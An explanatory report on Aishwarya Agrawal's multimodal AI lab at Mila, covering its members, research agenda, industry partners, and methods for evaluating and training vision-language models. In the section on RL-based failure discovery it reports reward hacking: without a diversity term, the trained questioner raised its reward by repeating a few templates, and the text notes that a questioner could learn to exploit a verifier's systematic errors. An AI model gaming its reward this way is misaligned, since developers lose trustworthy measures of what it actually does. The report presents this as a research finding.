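# Aishwarya Agrawal's research group at Mila: people, research agenda and collaborations

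## Who works in the group, what does it study and who are its partners?

The Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Research (MAIR) Lab is a Montreal group that studies AI models that handle images and language together. Its leader, Aishwarya Agrawal, is an assistant professor of computer science at Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute that houses the group. The group spends most of its effort testing what such models can do and finding ways to train them that a university can afford.

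A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text as input. Some VLMs produce text, such as a description of a photograph, and researchers often call these "multimodal LLMs" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). Others only score how well an image and a sentence match. The best known of these is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation. OpenAI trained them together on captioned images so that a photograph's representation is similar to that of its own caption but not to those of other captions. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training. A user writes out "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the sentence whose representation is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

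A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a free-form question about an image, such as how many people are waiting at a bus stop. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms.

### From a dataset to a lab

Agrawal started with VQA. In AIhub's February 2026 interview, *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning*, she recalls that in 2015 computer vision researchers mostly tested models on classification, training them on a fixed list of categories and then checking whether they could tell dogs from cats, for example. She thought this didn't match how people would want to use such a system, since a blind person would ask whatever question came up about what was in front of them. She and her collaborators at Georgia Tech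 therefore proposed open-ended VQA, collected a large dataset for it, and ran yearly competitions at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. By her account, performance on the dataset has improved by about 25% in the ten years since.

The models that other researchers built on the dataset had similar average scores, and Agrawal wanted to know where they failed. Many made little use of the image and relied on regularities in the language of the dataset. For example, if nearly every training question about the colour of a banana has the answer "yellow", a model can answer "yellow" without using the image and be wrong only when the banana is another colour. Agrawal's later doctoral work focused on new architectures, training objectives and evaluation protocols to counter this.

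She worked with Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh during her PhD, which she finished in August 2019, and was a full-time research scientist at DeepMind from that month until December 2020, according to Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal*. The research organisation CIFAR appointed her a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2020 and renewed the appointment in 2025, according to CIFAR's *Aishwarya Agrawal*. The earliest PhD student on her lab's roster, Oscar Mañas, started in September 2021.

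### The people

The MAIR Lab's roster lists nine students, but three of them have left the group.

One of them is Mañas, whose interests range from efficient ways of connecting vision and language models to the generation and evaluation of images. His thesis is titled *Towards efficient, reliable and measurable vision-language systems*, and according to his CV, his PhD ran from 2021 to 2025. Since October 2025 he has been a research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs in Zurich, where he works on real-time interactive video and on distillation, the compression of large generative models into faster ones.

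Saba Ahmadi took a master's degree under Agrawal and stayed on as a research assistant, working on fine-grained image understanding, image editing and automatic evaluation. In October 2025 Ahmadi joined Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, and now studies reasoning in language models. Kanishk Jain interned at the same lab from September 2025 to January 2026. Jain is still a PhD student at Mila, but now lists Sarath Chandar and Ross Goroshin, not Agrawal, as advisers. Jain has continued to work with Agrawal's group, and is first author of a 2026 paper with them on training one model to find questions that another gets wrong.

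Le Zhang works on visual representations and, more recently, on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model to produce outputs that receive higher numerical rewards. He expects to finish his PhD in 2026. Zhang says he started the PhD in 2022, while the lab lists 2023, probably because he moved early from the master's to the doctorate, for which he received a scholarship in 2023.

Qian Yang has been a PhD student with Agrawal since September 2023. The lab's roster lists her main subjects as compositional VQA, meaning questions whose answer depends on how the parts of a scene fit together, and the explainability of multimodal models. Rabiul Awal began a PhD a year later and studies object-centric representations, which describe a scene as a set of separate objects instead of a single list of numbers. Mila's page on Awal includes a paper on CTRL-O, a method that lets a user specify in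 words which objects the model should pick out.

Shravan Nayak is the group's specialist on culture and a lead author of its two cultural benchmarks, CulturalVQA and CulturalFrames. Nayak argues that the topic matters for robustness as well as fairness, on the hypothesis that a model that copes with unfamiliar customs should also cope better with rare cases in general. Nayak's *CV* lists a master's from 2023 to 2025, on a fast track into a PhD that began in 2025.

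The roster lists Ankur Sikarwar as a master's student since September 2024. Sikarwar's 2026 papers listed by Mila are largely about spatial reasoning. One of them, COSMIC, presents a test in which two models view the same room from different positions and must exchange information about it. Sarvjeet Singh Ghotra, a PhD student since September 2024, works on reinforcement learning and vision-language models.

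### The agenda

Agrawal told AIhub that models have now mastered the basic perception skills of ten years ago, and that this frees researchers to work on bigger questions. She wants to know how to make models work across cultures and meet the expectations of people in them. She also wants training to need less data, because the newest models require millions or billions of examples, which puts them out of reach for universities. A more basic problem is how to learn visual representations that are compatible with language, given how different vision and language are. She is also extending her work to embodied AI, meaning systems that act through a body such as a robot's.

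Her remark about perception is more positive than what she had said three months earlier. In the abstract of a talk for MS2Discovery (2025), an institute at Wilfrid Laurier University, she wrote that vision-language models "still fail embarrassingly" at counting objects, at spatial relationships and at representing different cultures. Results from the group's own benchmarks fit the abstract better. For instance, VisMin, which uses pairs of images that differ in a single respect, exposed weaknesses in counting and spatial relations.

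In the interview, Agrawal says she would like to know how the representations a model learns by generating images differ systematically from those it learns by telling images apart. Diffusion models, the usual technology for generating images, make excellent pictures, but their internal representations work badly even for a task as simple as image classification. If researchers could close this gap, one model could both understand and generate images without a separate image encoder for each job.

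Her example for embodied AI is making an omelette. A language model can list steps such as breaking an egg, whisking it and putting it in the pan, but roboticists reply that the hard part is how to hold the egg and how much force to apply. Agrawal hopes that models trained on internet data have learned some of this physical knowledge and that researchers can find a way to extract it, though she grants that VLMs have yet to prove useful for this.

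Agrawal makes no statement about catastrophic risk from AI in the interview, the biographies or the talk abstract. The closest mention is "reliable, explainable and safe multimodal AI" in a list of her research themes.

### Training with less

MAPL, from 2023, is the group's oldest answer to the cost problem. Mañas and colleagues took an existing image model and an existing language model, left both unchanged, and trained only a small network that translates the first model's representations into ones the second can use. According to Mila's summary, MAPL matched or beat similar methods with "orders of magnitude fewer" trained parameters, and training took a few hours on modest hardware. SAIL, by Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2025), also starts from ready-made models, but uses them to build a rival to CLIP. It matches the representations of an image model and a language model, and needs about 6%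 of the image-caption pairs used to train models like CLIP. Training took five hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip, and the result scored 73.4% in zero-shot classification on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, against 72.7% for CLIP. (The 6% excludes the data used to train the two ready-made models, so the saving is much larger for a lab that can download them than for the field as a whole.) PROGRESS, by Shivam Chandhok, Yang and colleagues, reduces the data needed at a later stage, when developers teach a VLM to follow instructions. It tracks how fast the model is improving at each skill and draws the next examples from the skills where improvement is fastest, skipping what the model has already mastered and what is still too hard. Nobody has to write answers in advance, because the method requests them only for the examples it selects. Chandhok and colleagues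 report that it needs "much less data and supervision" than rival methods, but their summary gives no percentage.

SAIL also examines which visual representations suit language. Zhang and his co-authors borrowed an idea from linear probing, where researchers freeze a model, train one simple layer on top and test how well it performs. They found that image models line up better with language when their representations gather similar images into tight clusters. This clustering mattered more than whether a straight boundary can separate the categories, which is what a standard linear probe measures.

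Since 2025 the group has expanded well beyond question answering, mostly using RL. For the image editor EARL, Ahmadi, Awal, Sikarwar and colleagues compared training on example edits, step-by-step reasoning and RL. The most successful approach was RL with a large multimodal model evaluating each edit. REARANK, by Zhang, Bo Wang and colleagues, is a language model that uses no images and reasons about a list of search results before reordering them. With just 179 annotated training examples, it performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4, which was an old model by then. DRIFT (2026) is an agent that uses a single network both to predict what will happen next in its environment and to choose its actions. It is competitive with specialised methods on three sets of video-game tasks.

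DRIFT is the closest of these to Agrawal's stated interests, though it deals with games, which are still far from physical tasks such as handling eggs. Its developers found that the representations a network learns by generating images were not good enough for choosing actions, which is her diffusion puzzle in a new setting. They got better results by also training the network to predict its own next internal state.

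### The partners

Agrawal is the group's link to Google. Her biographies have long described her as spending one day a week at Google DeepMind as a research scientist, and AIhub repeated this in February 2026. *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), an image-editing benchmark paper from June 2026, gives her affiliation as Google Research, with a footnote that she did part of the work while at Google DeepMind. The French version of Mila's *Aishwarya Agrawal* page lists TECCI among her publications but still gives her post as Google DeepMind. The two are separate divisions of Google, and the footnote suggests she moved from DeepMind to Google Research in the first half of 2026. Google Research is the better guess for her current post, since researchers write their own affiliations on papers, while institutional biographies go out of date.

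TECCI has five authors, all with Google affiliations and none of them Agrawal's students, so this part of her work is separate from the lab's. The affiliations are also relevant when reading the results, because a Google model came first.

The group's tie to Meta formed through one student, Mañas, who interned at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, in 2023 to work on image generation under Adriana Romero-Soriano and Michal Drozdzal. He returned to them as a visiting researcher from 2024 to 2025 while Agrawal remained his PhD supervisor. The collaboration produced two methods. OPT2I rewrites prompts so that the generated image fits them better, and reward-guided decoding steers a VLM's text as the model generates it. Meta's *Oscar Mañas* page lists Agrawal, Drozdzal and Romero-Soriano as co-authors of the reward-guided decoding paper. Agrawal also contributed to a long introduction to vision-language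 modelling that Meta published in 2024 with about forty authors.

More of the group's students have spent time at ServiceNow, a business-software company with a research lab in Montreal. ServiceNow's research pages list Rabiul Awal and Shravan Nayak as visiting researchers, and Zhang held the same position from February to July 2025. The company is interested in agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does, and the students worked on these. Nayak built the dataset for UI-Vision, a benchmark that covers 83 desktop applications. People demonstrated tasks in each application, and annotators marked the elements on screen and recorded every click, drag and keystroke. The benchmark tests whether a model can find a named element, understand the layout or predict the next action. Even strong models of the time did poorly with professional software and with operations such as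 drag-and-drop.

GroundCUA, which Awal co-authored, supplies training data for the first of those skills, finding the thing on screen that an instruction refers to. It contains 56,000 screenshots from 87 applications, with more than 3.56 million human-checked annotations. The models that the team trained on it achieved the best results known at the time on five benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the training data that earlier work used. ServiceNow also collaborates on the lab's own subjects, since Sai Rajeswar, a ServiceNow researcher, co-authored both EARL and DRIFT.

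Apple's part is smaller and, like Meta's, depends on a single student. Zhang interned there from July to September 2025, working on benchmarks for spatial reasoning, and again from February to August 2026, working on RL for multimodal agents. SFI-Bench, which he presented at CVPR 2026 with Agrawal as a co-author, covers the same subject as his first internship. It has over 1,500 expert-written questions about videos filmed while walking through indoor spaces. Some questions concern layout, such as counting only the objects that meet a condition, and others concern use, such as which objects work together or what to do when an appliance breaks down. Models had trouble combining memory of a room with knowledge of the objects in it.

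Much of the group's traceable funding is public. Agrawal's chair is part of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which CIFAR runs. The governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec fund CIFAR, as do private donors. Zhang holds a C$100,000 doctoral scholarship from Québec's research fund. Nayak received C$8,000 from Mila in 2025 for the work on culture.

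## How does the group measure whether a model is right, and how does it use the measurements?

A model can phrase the answer to an open question in many ways, so marking it takes judgement. People are good at this but slow and expensive, so researchers rely mostly on automatic judges, which are formulas or models that score another model's output. Agrawal's group has documented where such judges go wrong and built several of its own. Since 2024, the group has used judges to steer models as well as to grade them.

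The standard judge for VQA is a formula. Ten people answer each question in advance. If n of them gave exactly the model's answer, the model scores

min(n / 3, 1)

An answer earns full marks if it matches those of three or more annotators, a third if it matches one, and nothing if it matches none. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the problem with this rule. Asked "What is flying in the sky?" about a photograph, the model answered "kite", but the annotators had written "kites", so the answer scored 0. All five people who later checked the answer accepted it.

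### From matching words to judging answers

The strictness did less harm when researchers trained and tested a model on the same dataset, because the model learned the annotators' habits, such as writing "on table" where others would write "table". In a DeepMind study, Agrawal and colleagues removed this advantage by training two models of the time, ViLBERT and ALBEF, on each of four datasets separately and testing every version on all four. Researchers call a test out-of-distribution when its data differ systematically from the training data. The four datasets are VQAv2, the second edition of the original VQA dataset; GQA, which has template questions that often need several steps of reasoning; Visual Genome, which has questions about whole images or parts of them; and VizWiz, which has questions from visually impaired people about their own photographs. The table gives ALBEF's VQA accuracy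 in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on VQAv2 | Tested on GQA | Tested on Visual Genome | Tested on VizWiz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAv2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Visual Genome | 33.4 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 47.1 |

On each dataset's test, the version trained on that dataset did best. The smallest drop from switching datasets was about 5 points, when the version trained on VQAv2 was tested on Visual Genome. The largest drops were on VizWiz, the only dataset whose questions came from people who needed the answers. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly learning to solve a particular benchmark. Accuracy even depended on how the questions were worded. When the right answer was "chair", ViLBERT's accuracy was 48% on a dataset that usually asks what someone is sitting on, but 38% on one that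 asks what kind of furniture something is.

Part of the loss came from the scoring formula. The researchers also had five people check each answer in a large sample, and counted an answer as correct if at least four accepted it. This raised measured accuracy by up to 33.5 points, and on most of the datasets the out-of-distribution scores rose more than the others. A gap remained, though, so the models were in fact worse on unfamiliar data.

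*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) replaced word matching with scoring by a language model. Its metric, LAVE, gives the language model a description of the task, eight worked examples, the question, the human answers and the answer to be scored. The language model writes a short justification and then a rating r from 1 to 3, which LAVE converts into a score of (r − 1)/2, so an incomplete answer can score 0.5. The language model never receives the image, and adding a caption made little difference. For the question "What country's flag is shown?", the human answers were "usa" and "united states of america". The answer "american" scores 0 under the old formula and 1 under LAVE.

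To test the metric, they collected human verdicts on about 22,100 answers and compared each metric's ranking of the answers with the human ranking, using a rank correlation on which 100 means perfect agreement. VQA accuracy reached 60.1. The best of the older alternatives, which gives partial credit for similar spelling, reached 63.9, and LAVE with GPT-3.5 as the judge reached 68.9. The gain was modest overall but large on datasets with only one human answer per question. On Visual Genome, for instance, the correlation for answers from the model BLIP-2 rose from 41.2 to 60.2. LAVE's mistakes tend to be accepting wrong answers. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" With weaker VQA models, which are wrong more often, VQA accuracy did about as well as LAVE.

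Image captions have the same problem. CLIPScore and similar metrics need no human-written captions because they measure how well the caption's representation matches the image's. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) tested three such metrics on pairs of captions, one correct and one incorrect, that shared most of their words. All three failed to rank the correct caption first about 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 15.4% for people.

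*Decompose and Compare Consistency* (Yang, Yan and Agrawal, 2024) presents a method for judging whether to trust a model's answer when the correct one is unknown. The method splits the question into simpler ones, uses the replies to produce a second answer, and accepts the original if the two agree. On average, this predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence did.

These studies are now dated. GPT-3.5 could only read text, while the judges in the group's 2026 papers are multimodal models that take the image as input. *FLEUR* (2024) also uses a multimodal model to score captions. It explains its score and still needs no human captions. The verifier in the group's latest system reasons step by step before giving a verdict, so one model now does some of the work that Yang's method imposed from outside. Swapping datasets has also become a weaker test, because current models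 train on so much of the internet that it is hard to be sure any public dataset is new to them. The group's recent work avoids this problem by writing new questions for each model and by using photographs that have never been online.

### Training one model to find another's mistakes

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) takes the first route. Its system has three models. The questioner receives a photograph and writes several questions about it in one pass, so that each can differ from the ones before. The answerer, the model under test, replies. The verifier checks whether each question is valid and whether the reply is correct. A valid question is grammatical, stands alone, requires the image and has one clear answer. Only the questioner is trained. Training makes it more likely to write questions like those that received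 a higher reward than their group's average, and less likely to write questions like the others.

The reward for a question is

R = D × V × (1 − C) − (1 − V)

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one, C is 1 if the answerer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and D measures how different the question is from earlier ones. Suppose D is 0.5. A valid question that the answerer gets wrong earns 0.5 × 1 × 1 − 0 = 0.5. If the answerer gets it right, the reward is 0.5 × 1 × 0 − 0 = 0. An invalid question earns 0 − 1 = −1, whatever the reply.

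D has two parts. One is high when the question's meaning is far from that of earlier questions about the same image that the answerer got wrong. The other is 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of stored questions with the same first two words. Once nine stored questions begin with "How many", the next one scores only a tenth of the maximum on this part, which encourages the questioner to vary its questions. When Jain and colleagues removed both parts, the answerer failed on 66.7% of valid questions, the highest rate in the study, but the questioner achieved this by repeating a few templates. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted.

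In the main experiment, the questioner and answerer were both Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The images were 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, graded the results.

| Method | Valid questions (%) | Valid questions answered wrongly (%) | Distinct skills tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained questioner | 83.7 | 32.2 | 109 |
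| Training on existing hard questions | 83.9 | 37.0 | 99 |
| Repeated training on its own successes | 88.4 | 38.4 | 103 |
| ConMe, an earlier prompting method | 76.6 | 39.9 | 107 |
| RL | 83.4 | 47.6 | 126 |
| RL after training on existing hard questions | 86.7 | 50.7 | 109 |

Jain and colleagues write in their conclusion that RL found 16% more failures than the best baseline, 126 against 109. But in the table, these numbers count the skills that the questions test, such as reading a sign or comparing parts. The failure rate rose from 39.9% to 47.6%, or about 19% in relative terms. RL also led to questions that no other method produced, for example about damage to objects or how connectors fit together. Starting from existing hard questions, shown in the last row, gave the highest failure rate of the six methods but no more skills than the untrained questioner.

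Larger answerers failed less often. With the same questioner, the failure rate fell to 29.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, though a larger questioner raised it to 39.0%. Recognising signs and logos stayed difficult at every size, whereas failures at spotting fine differences fell from 58% to 12%. The study tested no answerer above 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how many failures the method would find in the strongest models of 2026.

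Other researchers are automating the same search. In *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain (a different Jain) and colleagues (2026) look for combinations of conditions, such as a nearby pedestrian and bad weather, under which a model consistently goes wrong. They found that models gave driving advice that would have led to crashes in simulation. The failures they identify are easier to act on than a list of skills, but someone first has to choose the relevant conditions for each field.

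### Grading edited images

TECCI, the image-editing benchmark from Agrawal's work at Google, uses 1,934 photographs that one of its authors had taken over several years and never put online. Gemini wrote 7,020 of the 7,550 edit requests, and the authors wrote the other 530, which proved harder.

Five people rated each edit from 1 to 5 on whether it followed the instruction, left the rest of the picture alone and looked natural. The ratings covered 1,315 requests and five leading image-editing models, for a total of 32,875 judgements. An edit counts as a success only if it averages at least 4.5 on all three criteria. Google's Nano Banana Pro had the highest success rate, at 22.3%, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 had the lowest, at 5.7%.

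These low figures partly reflect a demanding standard. Average ratings were around 4, and Nano Banana Pro passed each criterion separately between 38% and 46% of the time. GPT Image 1.5 followed instructions about as well as the others, but it left the rest of the picture intact in only 9.6% of cases. People seem to have minded this less when they chose the image they preferred. In those comparisons, GPT Image 1.5 beat ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite on the handwritten requests, although Seedream had succeeded on twice as many of them. So even with human raters, the ranking depends on what they are asked to judge.

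### From scores to controls

A score that can rank finished outputs can also guide a model towards better ones. Mañas, working with Meta's FAIR lab, developed two methods that do this without retraining the model that produces the outputs.

Text-to-image models often leave out objects, draw the wrong number of them or give one object's colour to another. In *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024) tackled this by rewriting the prompt. Their method, OPT2I, generates four images from the user's prompt and scores how well they match it. A language model receives the prompt and its score and proposes five new versions. OPT2I generates images from these, scores them against the user's original prompt, and returns the five best prompts so far to the language model. It repeats this up to 30 times and keeps the highest-scoring prompt.

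A plain CLIPScore was too coarse, because a single number gives the language model no information about what is missing. One of the replacements breaks the prompt into yes-or-no questions. For "a bike lying on the ground, covered in snow", the questions are whether there is a bike, whether it is lying on the ground and whether snow covers it. A VQA model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

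OPT2I raised consistency scores by up to 24.9% on a set of difficult prompts and 12.2% on COCO captions, without lowering image quality by the usual measure. Much of this came from trying many prompts. In one setting on COCO, OPT2I gained 11.2 points, while a language model that wrote the same number of paraphrases without feedback gained 10.7. The same score guided the search and measured the gain, so some of the improvement may come from images that just score well on that particular measure.

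The second method deals with image descriptions, in which VLMs often mention objects that aren't there. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, let the VLM write 30 candidates for the next sentence, score the description so far with each one added, keep the best and repeat until the description is complete. The score is

w × (reward for avoiding invented objects) + (1 − w) × (reward for mentioning objects present)

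The first reward, for avoiding invented details, comes from a small model trained on pairs of better and worse descriptions. The second, for coverage, comes from comparing the description with the output of an object detector. The user sets w, the weight on the first reward, between 0 and 1, and the second reward gets the remaining weight. Suppose one description scores 0.9 for avoiding invented details and 0.4 for coverage, while another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With w at 0.5, their combined scores are 0.65 and 0.70, so the fuller description ranks higher. With w at 1, the more careful description ranks higher because only the first reward counts.

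When LLaVA-1.5 described COCO photographs, setting w to 1 cut the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image from 15.05% to 4.53%. However, the descriptions covered only 76.0% of the objects present, down from 81.3%. The best compromise was setting w to 0.25, which cut the share of invented objects to 7.67% with no loss of coverage. The method is slow, taking about 15 seconds per description instead of 1.4. It also helps newer models less, because they invent fewer objects to begin with. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the share fell only from 5.8% to 4.4%.

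### How reliable are the judges?

Jain and colleagues found that Gemini agreed with human raters in 80% of cases on whether a question was valid and in 75% on whether the answerer had failed. In TECCI, Agrawal and colleagues report that their automatic judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human result 74.7% of the time.

Such percentages can make a judge look better than it is when most cases have the same outcome. Averaged over the five editors, people passed about 17% of the edits in TECCI, so a judge that failed every edit would agree with them 83% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 74.7%, but if it is simple agreement on success or failure, it is lower than that 83%. The 80% for validity has a similar weakness, since Gemini accepted 83% of the RL questioner's questions. If people accept about the same share, a judge that accepted every question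 would do just as well.

Better evidence for the TECCI judge comes from a measure that corrects for chance, on which 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters scored between 0.56 and 0.61 with one another, depending on the criterion, and the automatic judge scored between 0.52 and 0.61 with them. On single ratings, then, it was nearly as close to people as they were to each other. That still didn't preserve the ranking of the editors:

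| Editor | Success according to people (%) | Success according to the automatic judge (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana Pro | 22.3 | 19.8 |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 16.7 | 18.6 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

Second and third place swap, and the gap between first and fourth shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.2. Some of this may be because the human figures cover a sample and the automatic ones cover the whole benchmark. Two of the editors are Google's, like the judge, but the overall results show no sign of bias towards them, since Seedream gained most from the switch. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the judge scores too high on two of the three criteria, but they defend its overall score as a robust way to rank models when human ratings are unavailable. The table supports using the score to tell GPT Image 1.5 from the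 rest, but not to rank the top four, which are too close together.

In training, the effect of a verifier's errors depends on whether they are random. Suppose a verifier misjudges a random quarter of answers. The answerer would appear to fail 25% of the time on questions it always gets right, and 75% of the time on questions it always gets wrong. The verifier would still rank these questions correctly, but the difference between them would be halved, so the questioner would learn more slowly. Random errors at the same rate in the final marking would also make the benefit of RL look too small, and the true lead over ConMe would be about 15 points rather than 7.7.

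Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones, because RL steers the questioner towards whatever earns a reward. If the verifier tends to misjudge a certain kind of question, the questioner will learn to ask it. Ambiguous questions are one risk. A question that Jain and colleagues present as a success asks which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign above it. It's hard to say what a correct answer would look like. Cultural mistakes are another risk, since automatic metrics tend to miss them.

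The 80% and 75% figures describe Gemini, so they don't establish how common such errors were in the main experiment, where the verifier that supplied the reward was a different model, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking. Jain and colleagues reply that Gemini is independent of the training, and that their human study confirms the extra failures are genuine. Gemini's independence does help, because a questioner that had only learned to exploit Qwen's mistakes should do badly when Gemini marks the answers, unless the two models make the same mistakes.

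Reward-guided decoding shows that a mediocre reward model can still be useful. The reward model for avoiding invented objects scored the better description higher in 82% of pairs similar to its training data, but in only 68% of pairs from another dataset. Using it still reduced invented objects by about 70% on a standard benchmark that scores descriptions independently of the reward model. This is likely because the method only chooses among 30 sentences the VLM generates on its own, whereas a questioner in training can learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

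## Do the models grasp how objects, attributes and positions combine?

CLIPScore and similar metrics did little better than guessing when Ahmadi and Agrawal gave them two captions that shared most of their words. The likely cause is how developers train models like CLIP. The model only has to score an image's own caption above the others in the same training batch, which are nearly always about something else. If the image shows a horse eating grass and the other captions are about pizzas, trains and tennis players, recognising the horse is enough. The model could give "grass is eating the horse" the same score as "horse is eating the grass", and training would never penalise it.

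The arithmetic shows why. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for choosing among captions is

−log( e^S(correct caption) / sum of e^S(caption) over all captions in the batch )

where S is the caption's similarity score with the image. When the unrelated captions score far lower than the correct one, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss close to 0, so the model has almost nothing left to learn. Now add the scrambled caption, with the same score as the correct one. The fraction falls to 1/2, the loss rises to 0.69, and the model can reduce it only by telling the two apart. Researchers call such a caption a hard negative, meaning a wrong caption that differs only slightly from the right one. The ability they hope to teach with it is compositionality, which means understanding a scene or sentence from its parts and how they combine.

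### Training on wrong captions

The group's first attempt, *Contrasting intra-modal and ranking cross-modal hard negatives to enhance visio-linguistic compositional understanding* (Zhang, Awal and Agrawal, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest. It extended NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained on captions with swapped words, by adding more kinds of hard negative and two new loss terms.

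Their software makes up to four hard negatives from each caption. It swaps two nouns to change a relation. It changes an attribute, an action or an object by hiding an adjective, verb or noun and having a language model fill the gap, which might turn a wooden chair into a plastic one.

The intra-modal term compares text only with text. It pushes the representation of the correct caption away from those of its edited versions, which CLIP would otherwise represent almost identically. The ranking term brings in the image:

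max(0, S(wrong caption) − S(correct caption) + threshold)

If the correct caption scores 25, the wrong one 24, and the threshold is 3, the penalty is 24 − 25 + 3 = 2. Once the correct caption leads by 3 points, the penalty is 0 and this term stops widening the gap. The gap should be limited because the wrong caption is still mostly true of the image. The threshold is the average lead at the previous training step, up to a fixed cap, so the task gets harder as the model improves.

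The table gives accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks where the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect caption, so guessing scores 50. CE-CLIP is the new model. The second column shows results for CLIP after further training on COCO captions without hard negatives.

| Benchmark | CLIP | CLIP, more training | NegCLIP | CE-CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARO, relations | 59.3 | 61.7 | 80.2 | 83.0 |
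| ARO, attributes | 62.9 | 66.1 | 70.5 | 76.4 |
| VALSE | 65.3 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| VL-CheckList | 69.2 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| SugarCrepe | 73.1 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 85.2 |

Hard negatives produced most of the improvement, and the new loss terms added a little. In a version with more training data, adding hard negatives to the ordinary loss raised the average on the first four benchmarks from 64.6% to 75.4%, and the two new terms raised it to 79.0%. On VALSE, plain training on COCO came within a point of CE-CLIP. Zhang and colleagues also tested much larger versions of CLIP on VL-CheckList, and none matched their small model.

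### Do the models learn meaning or just spot edits?

During this training, every edited caption the model encounters is wrong. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues argue in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) that a model can therefore do well by learning to detect edits, whether or not they change the meaning. They tested this with hard positives, small rewordings that keep the meaning. For "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". A model gets credit only if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one.

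When the rewording replaced a word or phrase, CLIP's accuracy fell from 61.6% on the old test to 46.8% on the new one. Seven models trained on hard negatives fell further, by 24.4 points on average. DAC-LLM fell the most, from 87.6% to 48.9%. People scored 97% on both tests.

Part of the drop comes from the test itself, since random guessing scores 33.3% instead of 50%. Most of the seven models also beat the original CLIP. But the figures show how misleading the old benchmarks were. DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrank from 26 points to 2. It was also less consistent than CLIP, ranking one correct caption above the wrong one and the other below it in 40.1% of cases, compared with 23.2% for CLIP.

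CE-CLIP was not among the seven, but it is probably vulnerable. Its intra-modal term pushes edited captions away from the original, and its training includes no harmless rewordings to counteract this. Zhang and colleagues note that swapping nouns often produces implausible sentences that are easy to spot. CE-CLIP's gain on SugarCrepe, a benchmark designed to remove such giveaways, suggests that it learned more than how to spot implausible sentences, but SugarCrepe doesn't test harmless rewordings.

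Kamath and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training on one hard positive and one hard negative for each COCO caption. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised accuracy on the new test from 55.7% to 58.0% for replaced words and from 60.5% to 61.1% for swapped ones. These gains are small, and accuracy remained far below that of humans.

### Changing the image as well

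*VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) uses images as hard negatives. Each item in the benchmark has two images and two captions that differ in one object, attribute, count or spatial relation.

To change objects or attributes, the researchers started from COCO photographs. A language model edited the caption, for example by changing "dog" to "doll" in "A dog in the middle of the couch". A second model located the dog, and an image generator painted a doll in its place. Generators of the time were bad at changing the number or position of objects, so for those changes a language model planned a scene as a set of labelled boxes and a generator drew it. The researchers then swapped the positions of two objects or erased some of the objects.

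An automatic check removed 75% of the generated images. Human annotators checked the rest in four steps, and at least four out of five had to approve an item at each step. In the first step, they judged whether the image looked natural, the caption made sense and the two matched, and 26% of items passed. Spatial images did worst, with 22% looking natural. The final benchmark has 2,084 items.

The scores below are the percentage of items on which a model chose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption.

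| Model | Object | Attribute | Spatial relation | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| People | 83.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 87.1 | 46.8 | 68.4 |
| CLIP | 78.1 | 57.8 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| CLIP after VisMin training | 86.4 | 75.9 | 1.3 | 72.3 |
| Idefics2 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 4.8 | 47.0 |
| Idefics2 after VisMin training | 93.3 | 86.7 | 69.3 | 80.5 |

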